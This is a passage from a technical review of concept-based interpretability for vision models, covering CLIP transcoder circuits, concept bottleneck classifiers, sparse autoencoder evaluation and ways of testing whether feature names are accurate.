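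However, two-thirds of the icons spell out the answer, so the pooled figure of 74.3 per cent doesn't measure how often CLIP recognises an idea from a picture alone. If CLIP got all of the icons with written answers right, its accuracy on the purely pictorial ones would be only 22.9 per cent. If it often misread the writing, its accuracy on the pictures would be higher. Even 22.9 per cent is far above the 1 per cent expected from guessing among 100 words, so CLIP does seem to recognise some of these ideas from pictures alone.

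### Following a word back to the picture

CLIP's image encoder has 12 layers, and each contains a small network, called an MLP, that turns one vector into another. A sparse autoencoder would rebuild one of these vectors from a few features. Ding and colleagues instead trained a transcoder for each layer, which predicts the MLP's output from its input:

z = TopK(Ex + e)

MLP(x) ≈ b + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ

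Here x is the input, and E, e and b are learned. TopK keeps the 1,024 largest of 49,152 activations, and each d is the direction that a feature adds to the output. A transcoder approximates a step of the computation, so researchers can calculate how a feature in one layer affects features in later layers. When Ding and colleagues replaced all 12 MLPs with transcoders, CLIP's accuracy on the icons fell only from 74.3 to 72.9 per cent, but its first choice changed for about one icon in ten.

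They define the contribution of feature s to a later feature t as

A(s → t) = aₛ × ∂aₜ/∂aₛ

which is the activation of s multiplied by how much t changes for a small change in s. The tracing starts from the score for the target word, which gets a credit of 1, and works backwards. Each feature divides its credit among the earlier features that contributed to it, in proportion to their contributions. The method ignores negative contributions, so it leaves out anything that counts against the word.

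Suppose, using invented numbers, that a face feature contributes 0.6 to the score for "angry" and a flame feature contributes 0.2. Their credits are their shares of the total, 0.75 and 0.25. If the face feature receives 0.3 from a feature for curved lines and 0.1 from one for red, it passes 0.56 to the curved-line feature and 0.19 to the red one. If the flame feature depends only on the red feature, it passes on all of its 0.25, bringing the red feature's credit to 0.44. Ding and colleagues call this credit MassFlow, and the features that receive it form the icon's circuit. The average circuit has 162 features.

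Features in the first half of the network received most of the credit. This may partly reflect the method, which repeatedly passes credit from later features back to earlier ones. Visual properties such as colour and shape had the largest share throughout, but the shares for objects, abstract ideas and writing grew gradually in later layers.

The paths through the network only partly support the idea of concrete stand-ins. Some paths relied on objects, as the hypothesis predicts, but visual properties dominated many others from start to finish. Ding and colleagues also used a language model to compare the features' labels with the target word. The labels became steadily closer in meaning to the target along some paths, but along others they were closest early on, or moved away and came back.

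### A separate route for written words

Icons that are mostly writing produced a distinctive group of paths, which led from visual properties to features associated with letters. One path towards "bang" went from "black" and "stroke" through "cartoon" and "bright" to "font".

Ding and colleagues repeated the tracing on DINOv2. It has no text encoder, so they replaced the target word with either the average embedding of its icons or a combination of features associated with it. The broad pattern across layers was similar to CLIP's, but the route through writing was much weaker. This fits the controlled comparison by Liu and colleagues, in which training on captions made an encoder much better at answering questions about text in pictures.

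Written and pictorial cues can also mislead a model that acts on what it sees. Ding and colleagues constructed an example in which Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had to pick the best deal from three sizes of a product. It worked out the price per gram and correctly chose the large one. When they added a "BEST PRICE" badge to the medium size, the model skipped the calculation and chose the medium one. In another example, it judged a routine clean-up of old code to be more urgent than a security flaw because the clean-up had a red icon. The researchers didn't trace circuits in this model, so its mistakes may have a different cause from the pattern in CLIP.

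### Whether the cues have the right names

The labels come from GPT-5-nano, a small language model that accepts images. Ding and colleagues gave it each icon with the target word and had it list ten things in the icon. They pooled the answers for each target, and the model then marked which of the pooled labels applied to each icon. People who checked the results found that an average of 0.68 out of ten labels were missing from the icon, compared with 8.36 for random lists. The labels therefore describe the icons well, though they may not describe the features.

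Ding and colleagues measured how strongly each feature's activation correlated with each label across the icons for one target. For each icon, they discarded the labels that GPT-5-nano had marked as absent and kept the ten strongest of the rest. A feature that responds to both red things and circles would be labelled "red" in an icon without circles.

This makes the names easier to read, but it can hide mistakes. Suppose a feature responds to pointed orange shapes. In icons for "angry", most of these shapes will be flames, so the feature may get the name "fire". If the feature is also active for an orange star, that should count against the name. But the method removes "fire" from the possible labels for the star icon, so a reader of that circuit would not see the mistake.

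Ding and colleagues asked people to judge 300 links between a high-credit label and its target, along with 75 controls with mismatched targets. Three people judged each link. Among the real links on which a majority agreed, 45.6 per cent were metonymic, meaning the label was a specific cue from the same thing, event or situation. In another 21.3 per cent, the label named the target or a type of it, and in 7.7 per cent it represented the target by convention or comparison. Together, 74.6 per cent had one of these specific relations, compared with 22.9 per cent of the controls.

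The 74.6 per cent includes direct names, which aren't stand-ins for anything. Without them, the figure is 53.3 per cent. The control also makes the test fairly easy. GPT-5-nano chose the labels while looking at icons for the target, so almost any label from an "angry" icon is likely to relate more to anger than to an unrelated word. Comparing high-credit labels with low-credit labels from the same icon would be more informative. If people found both equally relevant, the result would reflect what designers put in icons rather than what CLIP uses to recognise them.

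### Whether captions explain the cues

Ding and colleagues tested whether CLIP had learned connections such as the one between "fire" and "angry" simply from captions that contain both words. They measured how much more often than chance each pair of words appeared in the same DataComp-1B caption, and compared this with the credit each concrete label received in the target's circuits. The average rank correlation was only 0.066 with ten icons per word and 0.075 with thirty. After correction for the number of tests, at most 5.2 per cent of the correlations were statistically significant.

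They conclude that the connections come from how the model organises visual information and meaning, and are not a simple by-product of the captions. The result is evidence against the idea that CLIP merely copies associations between words. But CLIP learns from pictures paired with captions, and a picture captioned "angry" can show flames without the caption mentioning fire. Enough pictures like this could teach the connection even if the two words never appeared together. Testing this would require counting how often flames appear in the pictures captioned "angry". Errors in the feature names and generic labels such as "stroke", which captions seldom mention, would also weaken the correlation.

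### Disturbing the paths

There is stronger evidence that the traced features matter. Ding and colleagues added random noise to the outputs of the features on the highest-credit paths and measured the change in the probability of the correct word. At the strongest noise level, disturbing features with 10 per cent of the credit reduced this probability by a factor of about 4, and disturbing features with 90 per cent reduced it by a factor of about 30. Disturbing the same number of random features outside the circuit changed the probability by less than 1 per cent.

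This is good evidence that the tracing finds features the prediction depends on, but the contrast with random features is probably exaggerated, because about 95 per cent of the transcoder features are inactive for any one icon. A stricter control would disturb equally active features outside the circuit.

In a second experiment, Ding and colleagues removed every feature outside the circuit and then restored those features, starting with the most active. The circuit by itself did no better than a random set of features. Restoring 3 per cent of the outside features brought the score for the target word back to about half its original value, and restoring 4 per cent brought it back to 98 per cent. With a random set in place of the circuit, restoring 4 per cent brought the score back to less than a quarter of its original value.

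They describe the circuit as a necessary backbone that needs only a small set of other features. But if the 4 per cent refers to all features outside the circuit, that set contains about 23,600 features, or roughly four-fifths of the number active for an average icon.

None of these interventions tests whether the features are named correctly, because noise has the same effect on a feature whatever it is called. Editing the picture would be a better test. One could remove the flames from an "angry" icon, as Schrodi and colleagues did with a saw blade, and see whether the feature's activation and the score for "angry" both fell. Replacing the flames with orange shapes that don't look like fire would then help to show whether the feature responds to fire or to orange shapes.

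### Translating abstract descriptions into concrete ones

If CLIP-like models handle concrete language better, changing the text instead of the model may help. In *Seeing the Abstract*, Talon, Girella and colleagues (2025) tried this with fashion, where product descriptions contain many words such as "chic" and "street ready". They found that abstract adjectives were about as frequent as concrete ones in FACAD, a fashion dataset. In LAION-400M, a large collection of general web captions, concrete adjectives such as "white" and "black" were much more common than abstract ones.

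Talon and colleagues describe a method, the Abstract-to-Concrete Translator (ACT), that pairs abstract product descriptions with concrete captions that a vision-language model writes from the photographs. ACT uses these pairs to learn how embeddings shift between the two kinds of description. When a new query arrives, a language model rewrites it in concrete terms, and ACT then applies the shift to its embedding. The retrieval model needs no further training.

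Talon and colleagues report that ACT outperforms fine-tuned models at finding the right photographs, both on the dataset that supplied the pairs and on a different one. But in a less favourable test in the supplement to *Seeing the Abstract*, ACT learned from the DeepFashion dataset and searched 5,000 examples from FACAD. Recall in the table is the share of an item's photographs that appear among the first 1 or 10 results, so recall at 1 is necessarily low for items with several photographs. The last column is the share of queries for which the first result showed the right item.

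| Method | Recall at 1 | Recall at 10 | Right item first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, unchanged | 8.5% | 40.4% | 44.1% |
| ACT | 8.2% | 38.8% | 42.6% |
| ACT without rewriting | 8.9% | 41.3% | 46.0% |
| SigLIP fine-tuned on DeepFashion | 9.3% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The full method did slightly worse than unmodified SigLIP. Without the rewriting it did slightly better, but fine-tuning still did better. Talon and colleagues blame FACAD's short and often ungrammatical descriptions, which led the language model to invent details or leave out important ones.

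Rewriting also doesn't always translate the abstract words. One DeepFashion description recommended a top for rushed mornings and a "relaxed aesthetic", and a language model rewrote it as "A slouchy, long-sleeved top made from ultra-lightweight fabric." The model kept the description's concrete details and dropped most of the rest. This may help a search, but we learn little from it about how a model could represent "relaxed".

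The shift is more relevant to that question because it changes only the query's embedding, so any improvement must come from information the photographs' embeddings already contained. On FACAD, the shift alone improved results by an average of 1.2 percentage points across six measures, which suggests that the original wording was a small part of the problem.

Talon and colleagues also tried queries with a single abstract word. "Serious neckline" returned blouses with tight or high collars, and "relaxed neckline" returned wide, soft V-necks. The cardigans returned for "sweet" had looser sleeves than those for "edgy", which were usually dark. These results fit the idea that a model can interpret abstract words through concrete cues, but the examples don't include results from the unmodified model, which might have made the same distinctions.

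## Which approach gives better classifiers and more recognisable concepts?

Researchers who propose a concept method usually report how well its concepts classify images. Words-first and features-first methods do this about equally well, and the best of each kind almost match a classifier that uses CLIP's embeddings directly. Fewer studies compare the concepts themselves with human labels, and the methods differ more in those comparisons.

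### Accuracy with the same encoder

The table compares six methods on CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP that turns each image into 768 numbers. The linear probe in the first row is an ordinary linear classifier trained on those numbers. Places365 contains photographs of scenes, and CIFAR-100 contains small images in 100 everyday classes.

The figures for V2C-CBM and LaBo come from *V2C-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), those for DCBM and Label-free CBM from Prasse and colleagues, and those for Discover-then-Name from Rao and colleagues. PCBM-ReD is the method from *Concepts from Representations*. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly. A dash means that these papers report no figure for that combination.

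| Method | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 83.9 | 55.4–55.6 | 98.0–98.1 | 87.5 | 84.5–85.7 |
| Label-free CBM | – | 49.4 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 80.1 |
| LaBo | 84.0 | – | 97.8 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| V2C-CBM | 84.1 | – | 98.0 | 86.4 | 83.0 |
| Discover-then-Name | 83.6 | 55.6 | 98.1 | 86.0 | – |
| DCBM (Mask R-CNN regions) | 77.8 | 52.1 | 97.7 | 85.6 | 82.4 |
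| PCBM-ReD | 84.5 | – | 98.1 | 87.3 | 84.8 |

On ImageNet, the accuracies of four methods are within a point of each other. LaBo and V2C-CBM start from words, Discover-then-Name starts from features, and PCBM-ReD finds features first but then builds its classifier from words that describe them. Whether a method starts from words or features therefore seems to matter little for accuracy.

PCBM-ReD comes closest to the linear probe's accuracy overall, largely because it picks the words whose embeddings best rebuild the image embeddings, then trains its classifier on the rebuilt versions. These are so similar to the originals that using them only changes CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, without further training, from 72.90 to 72.89 per cent. This shows that the words together preserve what CLIP needs to classify the images, but not that each word describes what it appears to describe.

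DCBM is about six points behind on ImageNet, where it uses 2,048 concepts for 1,000 classes. Prasse and colleagues found that using 4,096 concepts improved its accuracy on ImageNet, while 256 worked better for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They also report that DCBM was the most accurate on birds of the bottleneck models they compared, but V2C-CBM and PCBM-ReD were both more accurate, even though the linear probes in those two papers were about a point less accurate.

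The Label-free CBM row should be read with some caution because the method uses a smaller encoder, ViT-B/16, as its teacher. Rao and colleagues left it out of their own ViT-L/14 comparison for this reason. When they ran both methods with ViT-B/16, Discover-then-Name scored higher on ImageNet (79.5 against 75.4 per cent) and Places365 (55.1 against 50.6 per cent).

Changing the test images can reverse the ranking. Prasse and colleagues took classifiers trained on ImageNet photos and tested them on paintings, embroidery, comics and other renditions of 200 of the classes. Discover-then-Name made fewer errors than DCBM on photos of those classes (16.4 against 22.2 per cent) but more on the renditions (55.2 against 44.6 per cent).

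### What the methods cost to build

None of these six methods needs people to label concepts, but they have other requirements. For Discover-then-Name, Rao and colleagues train one autoencoder on about three million unlabelled pictures and reuse it for every task. Choosing a separate autoencoder for each dataset improved accuracy by at most 1.7 points. The shared autoencoder works less well for birds. With CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, *Concepts from Representations* reports 68.4 per cent accuracy for Discover-then-Name on the CUB bird dataset, compared with 72.1 for a linear probe.

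DCBM clusters the image regions and trains the classifier in between five minutes and two hours on one graphics card. V2C-CBM uses 200,000 unlabelled images and a list of common words, and needs no language model.

A language model helps most when there are very few labelled images. He and colleagues compared LaBo, whose concepts come from GPT-3, with V2C-CBM and a linear probe, and averaged the accuracy over their datasets:

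| Labelled images per class | LaBo | V2C-CBM | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0% | 57.8% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| 16 | 79.3% | 79.7% | 81.6% |
| All | 85.2% | 85.6% | 86.9% |

Using information from GPT-3 about what the classes look like beats the linear probe by 11 points with one image per class, but the linear probe is already ahead with four.

### Why arbitrary words can classify images

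High accuracy would be better evidence for the names if a classifier needed suitable names to achieve it. With enough words, it doesn't. Suppose a method computes the dot product of an image's embedding x with the embedding of every word on its list. Put the word embeddings in the rows of a matrix W, so that the list of scores is

s = Wx

A linear probe would score a class as a · x, for some list of weights a. If W contains as many linearly independent rows as x has entries, there is always another list of weights b for which

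b · s = a · x

If a bottleneck's word embeddings span the image embedding space, it can copy any linear probe exactly, whatever the words mean. For ViT-L/14, 768 words with linearly independent embeddings are enough, and many bottlenecks are larger than that.

The sleeping-dog example shows this on a small scale. "Dog" was the first entry of the embedding and "asleep" the second. Let "invoice" have the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "Tuesday" the embedding (0.8, −0.6, 0), and suppose we want to detect sleeping animals:

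| Picture | Embedding | "Invoice" score | "Tuesday" score | 0.8 × invoice − 0.6 × Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping dog | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Alert dog | (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Sleeping cat | (0, 0.7, 0.71) | 0.56 | −0.42 | 0.70 |

The last column is exactly the "asleep" entry of each embedding. The classifier works perfectly, but its explanation for why the animal is asleep would be a high score for "invoice" and a low score for "Tuesday", which have nothing to do with sleep.

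Some methods restrict the final layer in ways that rule out this trick. V2C-CBM's weights, for instance, are all positive and add up to 1 for each class, so it can't give "Tuesday" a negative weight. But a classifier that can combine thousands of words still has a lot of freedom.

Experiments with random words suggest that this happens in practice. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that large sets of attributes from a language model performed almost the same as random words on eight datasets. They also searched for small sets of useful attributes, and found that 32 attributes came close to the accuracy of thousands for the 200 bird species.

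Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) similarly found in *Waffling Around for Performance* that adding random words or characters to the class names in prompts improved CLIP's accuracy about as much as adding descriptions from a language model. But the shuffled descriptions that Zang and colleagues tried slightly lowered accuracy, perhaps because they named real features of the wrong class.

### Limiting the number of concepts

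In the toy example, a classifier limited to one word would fail with "invoice" but classify all three pictures correctly with "asleep". The alert dog scores 0.60 on "invoice" and the sleeping cat 0.56, which is the wrong order. Limiting the number of concepts therefore makes it harder for a classifier to succeed with arbitrary words.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng used this idea when they introduced VLG-CBM. Their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class:

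NEC = (non-zero weights in the final layer) / (number of classes)

A classifier with 200 classes and 1,000 non-zero weights has an NEC of 5, an average of five weights per class, however many concepts are on its full list. Methods are compared at the same NEC, including a strict setting of 5, so that none can gain accuracy simply by using more concepts.

This makes accuracy a fairer test, but NEC only counts weights, so it can't detect leakage like that of the "green floor" score in the red pill task. NEC also suits some designs better than others. It would count PCBM-ReD's whole vocabulary, because every word can influence every class, even though PCBM-ReD describes each image with only a few words. Rao and colleagues instead count how many concepts it takes to reach 90 per cent of the score behind a prediction. In their tests, lowering that number to just a few reduced accuracy only slightly.

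### A few concepts learned without concept labels

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, tried to get good accuracy from a short list of concepts. Their Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM) has no word list and no concept labels, only images and their classes. For each concept j, a small network turns the image into a vector cⱼ of 128 numbers and compares it with a learned prototype tⱼ:

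πⱼ = σ(cⱼ · tⱼ)

The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and πⱼ is the probability that the concept is present. The model then randomly draws a yes or no, with probability πⱼ of a yes. Training optimises the model to predict the class, rebuild the image from the active concepts, and keep each concept active in roughly a chosen share of images.

With 30 concepts for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, LCBM classified 57.8 per cent of images correctly, compared with 43.1 per cent for Label-free CBM and 57.6 per cent for a comparable network without a bottleneck. On birds, with the same ResNet-18 encoder, LCBM scored 7.4 points below such a network, although De Santis and colleagues say the loss is always below one or two points.

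LCBM's 30 concepts are easier to read than thousands, but each active concept passes on a vector of 128 numbers, not just a yes-or-no answer. An active concept's weight for each class depends on this vector, so it can change from image to image. Six active concepts pass on 768 numbers, more than the 512 that ResNet-18 produces. LCBM's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its concepts, as a person would read them, are enough to identify the class.

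The comparison with human labels is more informative. De Santis and colleagues paired the learned concepts with human-defined ones and calculated the average F1 score. SENN, an older method, also learns concepts without labels.

| Dataset | Human-defined concepts | LCBM | Label-free CBM | SENN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even or odd | Ten digits | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| MNIST, sum of two digits | Ten digits | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
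| CIFAR-100 | 20 groups of classes | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 14 types of lesion | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| CUB | 112 bird attributes | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

LCBM did better than Label-free CBM on four datasets and tied on skin lesions. The digit results are impressive, since the labels gave only whether a number was odd or even, or the sum of two digits. But digits are whole categories that look quite distinct. CIFAR-100's groups, such as large carnivores, follow directly from the class labels that LCBM learned from. Only the bird dataset tests attributes like wing colour, and LCBM's lead there is smaller, at 0.10.

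A concept can also be easy to recognise but give little information about the class. One of LCBM's CIFAR-100 concepts represented objects on a white background, and it helped the model classify a picture of a rat.

De Santis and colleagues also ran a user study with 72 people, who each answered 18 questions. Participants had to spot the image that didn't belong in a set, choose another image that did belong, and name what the images had in common. Half of the questions used LCBM's concepts and half used those of BotCL, another method that learns concepts without labels.

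People were up to 25 percentage points better at spotting the odd image with LCBM's concepts than with BotCL's, and up to 64 points better at choosing the matching one. They also agreed more on what to name LCBM's concepts. But BotCL was a fairly weak baseline, with lower F1 scores than SENN on every dataset in the table. The study didn't include Label-free CBM, so it can't show that people find LCBM's concepts easier to recognise than concepts that start from words.

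### Matching features to human labels

A feature can get a respectable F1 score for an attribute it carries no information about. If 30 per cent of birds have a striped breast, a feature that is active for every bird has a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.46. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares trained autoencoders with untrained ones.

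They trained four types of sparse autoencoder on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features. The human labels were all 312 of CUB's bird attributes and COCO's 80 object categories. A feature counted as present in an image if its activation was above zero.

The simplest test finds the single feature with the highest F1 for each attribute. This can underrate a dictionary that splits an attribute between several features, so Klotz and colleagues also test groups of features. Their procedure, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, first picks the feature that best fits the attribute. It then removes the images this feature covers and looks for another feature to cover the rest. It stops when a new feature no longer improves the group's F1, or when the group reaches a set size, normally three.

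Suppose there are eight images and the attribute is present in images 1 to 4:

| Feature | Active in images | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 3, 4 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The single-feature test chooses C, with an F1 of 0.80. The group procedure can instead use F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. It first picks A, which has no false positives, and then B, which covers the two remaining images. Together, A and B match the attribute perfectly.

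Groups of features matched the labels better than single features for every type of autoencoder. Choosing the features with the highest individual F1 scores worked much less well than building each group step by step, because the highest-scoring features tended to cover the same images. With ten features per group in a COCO dictionary of 2,048 features, choosing by individual F1 scored 0.16 above an untrained autoencoder, while the step-by-step procedure scored 0.40 above it.

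All the autoencoders still scored well below a supervised probe, a classifier trained on the embeddings with labels for one attribute. The embeddings therefore contain attribute information that a few on-or-off features don't capture. The probe has an advantage because it learns from the labels directly and can combine all the numbers in the embedding.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature can match a label for the wrong reason. The four top images for one feature matched to "sports ball" were all related to tennis, but one contained no visible ball. To find such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures meant to differ in only one respect. In 2,933 pairs, one attribute of a bird changed, such as its breast going from solid to spotted, and in 2,534 pairs an object disappeared from a COCO scene.

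They then checked whether the matched features switched on or off as they should:

score = (average change for the added attribute) − (average change for the removed attribute)

The change for one pair is 1 if the attribute's features switch on, −1 if they switch off and 0 if they don't change. If the "spotted" features switch on in 50 per cent of pairs and off in 5 per cent, while the "solid" features switch on in 10 per cent and off in 40 per cent, the score is 0.45 − (−0.30) = 0.75. The highest possible score is 2 for birds but 1 for COCO, where nothing is added.

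The edits weren't perfect. People checked every COCO pair in the final set, but not every bird pair. They rejected about 11 per cent of a sample of bird pairs that had passed an automatic check.

The features for attributes that should have stayed the same also changed in 21 per cent of cases for birds and 12 per cent for COCO. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but the rate for birds seems quite high, although some of the changes may come from imperfect edits. Random changes in both directions would mostly cancel out in the main score.

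### Trained, untrained and random features

Any useful measure of interpretability should give a trained autoencoder a better score than one with random weights. Klotz and colleagues tested whether their own two measures and three existing ones do this, and also compared the results with those for completely random activations.

Label matching was clearly worse for the untrained and random versions, and their score for edited images fell almost to zero. Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's images are, barely differed between the trained, untrained and random versions on either dataset. A second score failed on birds but not on COCO. A third, which measures whether images keep the same neighbours, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

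A good average monosemanticity score is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found anything people would recognise. Klotz and colleagues averaged the score over whole dictionaries, a use they acknowledge it wasn't designed for. It may still be useful for comparing individual features, the use that Pach and colleagues checked against human judgement.

### Larger dictionaries can match better and respond worse

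Even an untrained autoencoder matches the labels better as it grows, because more random features make a chance match more likely. After Klotz and colleagues subtracted this effect, top-k dictionaries for CLIP still matched bird attributes better as they grew, up to 2,048 features. But the dictionaries' response to edited pictures peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply, so many of the better matches were probably with something that accompanied the attribute, not the attribute itself.

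Similarly, on COCO, matching improved with dictionary size and then levelled off, while the response to removed objects declined in the larger dictionaries for three of the four types. The fourth, the nested Matryoshka type, kept improving up to 2,048 features, though its scores were lower overall. With DINOv2, the declines were generally milder, and Matryoshka dictionaries for birds responded best at the largest sizes.

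Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized dictionaries, but the best size probably depends on the training data. CUB has only about 6,000 training images, and two of the autoencoder types reconstructed embeddings of unseen bird images less accurately as their dictionaries grew, a sign of overfitting. Overfitting can't explain the COCO results, where reconstruction kept improving. Still, the largest dictionary in the study had 4,096 features. Rao and colleagues trained one twice that size on far more images, so the best size for their data could be quite different.

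### Features that the list leaves out

Klotz and colleagues point out that their method can't match a concept that nobody has labelled. CUB's attributes describe birds, so the score would not rise for a feature that reliably detected water behind the bird, or for DINOv2's features that respond to everything except the main object. The score is an average over the listed attributes, so it measures how many of them a dictionary recovers, not how many of the dictionary's features are meaningful.

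Mistakes in the labels also count against good features. For "striped breast", one of the top images clearly showed stripes but was mislabelled. Rare attributes are a problem too. The autoencoder was trained on very few birds with purple underparts, and none of the top images for that attribute showed one.

Klotz and colleagues suggest that vision-language models could write longer attribute lists automatically. Longer lists would give credit to more features, but the labels would also need to be accurate, and CLIP's labels for birds were often wrong in Debole and colleagues' tests.

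## What can be claimed from an explanation in named concepts?

Concept methods often explain a prediction with a short bar chart. For a photo that Rao and colleagues' classifier labelled a junkyard, the five longest bars were "corrosion" (+1.70), "car" (+1.12), "toaster" (+0.83), "van" (+0.63) and "abandoned" (+0.57). Each number is a feature's activation multiplied by its weight for "junkyard", so it is exactly what the feature adds to that class's score.

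A reader could easily take the chart to mean that another analysis of CLIP would find the same features, that their names are right, that they led the classifier to choose "junkyard", and that nothing else mattered much. Each of these claims needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | What could be wrong even after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is stable | Retrain the autoencoder with other random seeds and look for a close match | The name may be wrong, or the classifier may give the feature no weight |
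| The name fits | Check new images with and without the named thing, including pairs that differ only in that respect | The feature may have no effect on this prediction |
| The classifier uses the feature for this prediction | Set the feature to zero and see whether the prediction changes | The feature may respond to something other than what its name describes |
| The list covers what matters | Keep only the listed features, then remove only those, and compare the predictions | The names may be wrong, and retraining may produce a different list |

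An explanation can correctly give how much a feature adds to a score even if the feature's name doesn't describe what activated it. The feature behind the "toaster" bar adds 0.83 to the score, but Rao and colleagues attribute its activation to a corroded surface in the photo.

Even an exact contribution can exaggerate a feature's role. If "corrosion" added 1.70 to the scores for both "junkyard" and "landfill", it wouldn't help the classifier choose between them, because setting it to zero would lower both scores equally.

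The five bars add up to 4.85, but without the total score we can't tell how much of it they cover. If the model made the same prediction from these features alone, that would show they are enough. The other features could still matter, because they may also be enough on their own. The test for coverage therefore also removes the listed features.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) makes a similar point about whole dictionaries. It measures reconstruction, agreement with human labels and spatial coherence separately, on the grounds that no single score can establish an autoencoder's quality.

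### "Navajo" and "nevada" for a kasbah

Rao and colleagues explain a whole class by averaging each feature's contribution over the class's validation images. One scene class in Places365 is "Kasbah", a fortified building or quarter in a North African town. The top names for this class are "egyptian", "navajo", "medieval", "dubai", "malta", "verona", "ruins", "nevada" and "arabic".

"Arabic" and "medieval" are easy to understand, but the Navajo are a people of the American Southwest. There are at least three possible readings of the "navajo" feature:

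- It responds to desert architecture, such as the flat-roofed, earth-walled buildings found in both Morocco and the Southwest.
- It responds to something more general, such as a reddish-brown colour, and "navajo" was merely the nearest word on the list.
- CLIP learned from captions to group pictures connected with the Navajo, whatever they show, and kasbahs activate the same feature.

The readings predict different results for pictures chosen to separate them:

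| Test picture | Desert architecture | Reddish-brown colour | Association with the Navajo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kasbah recoloured grey | Active | Inactive | Unclear |
| A reddish-brown leather sofa | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Navajo silver jewellery on a white background | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

The results might be mixed, because a feature can respond to both earth walls and jewellery. Adding "mud-brick building" to the vocabulary would also show whether a closer name was available.

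"Nevada" has similar readings, with desert landscape in place of architecture, but the word could also refer to either the American state or the Sierra Nevada in Spain. The Spanish mountains stand behind the Alhambra, a Moorish fortress that looks much more like a kasbah than Las Vegas does. Pictures of the Alhambra, Las Vegas and empty desert would help to distinguish these possibilities.

Setting the "navajo" feature to zero for every kasbah photo would show how many predictions depend on it, but not which reading is right. Editing the photos would help more. If the feature turned off when the earth walls were replaced with glazed tiles of the same colour, colour alone couldn't explain why it had been active.

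The averages can also hide differences between photos. A feature that adds 5.0 to one photo in ten and nothing to the rest has the same average, 0.5, as a feature that adds 0.5 to every photo.

Rao and colleagues explain other place names in two ways. They suggest that "gibraltar" and "montserrat" appear for cliffs because CLIP learned to associate them in training. When "alps" and "everest" appear for a glacier, they conclude that the classifier also relies on what a scene looks like. Both explanations are plausible and either could apply to the kasbah, but the list of names isn't evidence for one over the other.

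### Choosing the names before the decomposition

In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) try to avoid naming features after discovering them. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), explains an existing image classifier without retraining it. This is an advantage over a concept bottleneck, which replaces at least part of the classifier people use.

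For each class, a language model proposes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for cats. LAD then makes copies of each image with a small red circle at a different point of a grid, and CLIP scores every copy against every phrase. The result is a rough map of where each phrase applies. With these maps in a matrix S, LAD minimises

‖A − SD‖², with no negative numbers in D.

Each row of A contains the classifier's activations at one place in an image, and each row of D is the concept vector for one phrase. CRAFT learns both the concept vectors and the amount of each concept at each place. LAD fixes the amounts at CLIP's scores and learns only the vectors. To explain a new image, LAD keeps the vectors fixed and calculates the amounts from the classifier's activations.

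This ties each vector to a phrase but doesn't guarantee that the phrase is right. If the maps for "pointy ears" and "whiskers" were identical because both covered the cat's head, swapping their vectors would leave the error unchanged.

Akash and colleagues also found that scores were fairly uniform across phrases before fitting and spread out afterward. They take this as evidence that the classifier, rather than CLIP, determines which concepts remain. That may be true, but the further the final amounts move from CLIP's maps, the less those maps support the names.

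Akash and colleagues use two scores to test faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. The insertion score is high if adding the most important concepts quickly restores the prediction, and the deletion score is high if removing them quickly destroys it. The table shows results for a ResNet-34 on 500 ImageNet classes. ICE, CRAFT and FACE are factorisation methods that don't name their concepts.

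| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| LAD with learned amounts instead of CLIP's maps | 0.942 | 0.507 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |

Akash and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that language helps the method find concepts that influence the classifier more. CLIP's maps clearly help this factorisation, but FACE scores higher on deletion without using any words.

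The comparison also doesn't show that the phrases need to be appropriate. One way to test this would be to give LAD random phrases, or phrases for a different class, and see whether the deletion score fell. Akash and colleagues report no such control, which is a serious gap given how well random words work in some bottleneck classifiers.

### What the generated phrases can omit

LAD's vocabulary contains only phrases of two or three words, so "striped" can't appear by itself. Its filters remove generic words and most phrases that repeat the class name. If images of the class are available, LAD also ranks phrases by their similarity to the class's average CLIP embedding. This ranking favours typical properties, so it could exclude a watermark that appears in a few photos but strongly affects the classifier. The language model might also never suggest a watermark.

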